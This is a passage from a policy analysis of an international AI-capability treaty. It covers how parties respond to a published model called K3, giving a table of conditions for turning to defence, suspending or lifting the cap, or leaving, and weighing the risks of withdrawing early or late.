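If the treaty was meant to keep a capability out of circulation and a published model has it, the parties can stop trying to contain that capability and prepare for its misuse. For cyberattacks, this means finding and repairing flaws in important software before attackers reach them. For biological weapons, it means screening orders for synthetic DNA, watching for outbreaks and stockpiling protective equipment. Scher and colleagues doubt that defence will always be enough, because some attacks, possibly including biological ones, may be cheap to carry out and extremely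 hard to stop. Even where defenders eventually win, attackers may have the advantage for a while. The parties can build these defences without leaving the treaty, so needing them is not a reason to leave.

### When each step is justified

The parties should agree on conditions before a release, when nobody knows whose laboratory will benefit. The conditions in each row apply together:

| Step | Conditions that would justify it |
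|---|---|
| Turn to defence, keep the cap | Independent tests find a dangerous capability in the published model. People can run it on widely available chips. There is no good evidence of a stronger unpublished model. |
| Suspend the cap for a fixed term | At least two independent sources show an unpublished lead. The parties expect it to be temporary, for example because the outsider is running short of chips. They have agreed on a ceiling and an end date. |
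| Lift the cap, keep inspections | The unpublished lead is growing. Serious offers and pressure have failed or would take too long. The main parties will still admit inspectors. |
| Leave | The outsider is close to a capability that threatens the country's security. Nothing the treaty allows can meet the threat. The other parties have refused a partial retreat. The country would still be safer after its rivals were free of the cap too. |

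K3 does not fully meet any of these sets of conditions. It comes closest to meeting the first, but the British and American testers found that its cyber abilities were well behind those of the best closed models.

Whether the last condition for leaving can be met depends on which countries are in the treaty. In case A, it is very hard to meet, because if either the United States or China left, it would free the other from the cap. In case B, an American withdrawal would mainly free the laboratories of allies, so it would do less harm, and the allies would probably agree to a partial retreat anyway. In case C, the parties have far fewer chips than the United States, so they could not expect to catch up by leaving, and they would lose their restraints on each other.

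A country that leaves too early may act on an estimate that turns out to be wrong, as the naval powers did in 1938 when they raised their limit in response to a rumour. Other members are likely to leave too, and the models these countries train will still exist if everyone later wants to return. The country that leaves also stops adding to the parties' pressure on the outsider, which may have been about to work.

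A country that leaves too late may be unable to catch up. The notice period and the training run take months, and the MIRI draft's ban on research would lengthen the delay because experienced staff would have moved to other work or to the outsider. A party can reduce this risk without breaking the rules by keeping a skilled team employed on permitted safety research, maintaining its monitored data centres, and writing down in advance what evidence would make it give notice. The Pentagon's permitted research before 2019 served a similar purpose.

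For a model like K3, leaving early is clearly more dangerous than leaving late. This would change if the outsider privately had a much stronger model that could do a large part of the outsider's AI research. A delay of a few months might then determine whether a party could ever catch up, and officials would have to advise on incomplete evidence. The best first step would be to lift the cap but keep inspections, so that the party's laboratories could start work while the party continued to monitor the other parties' work.
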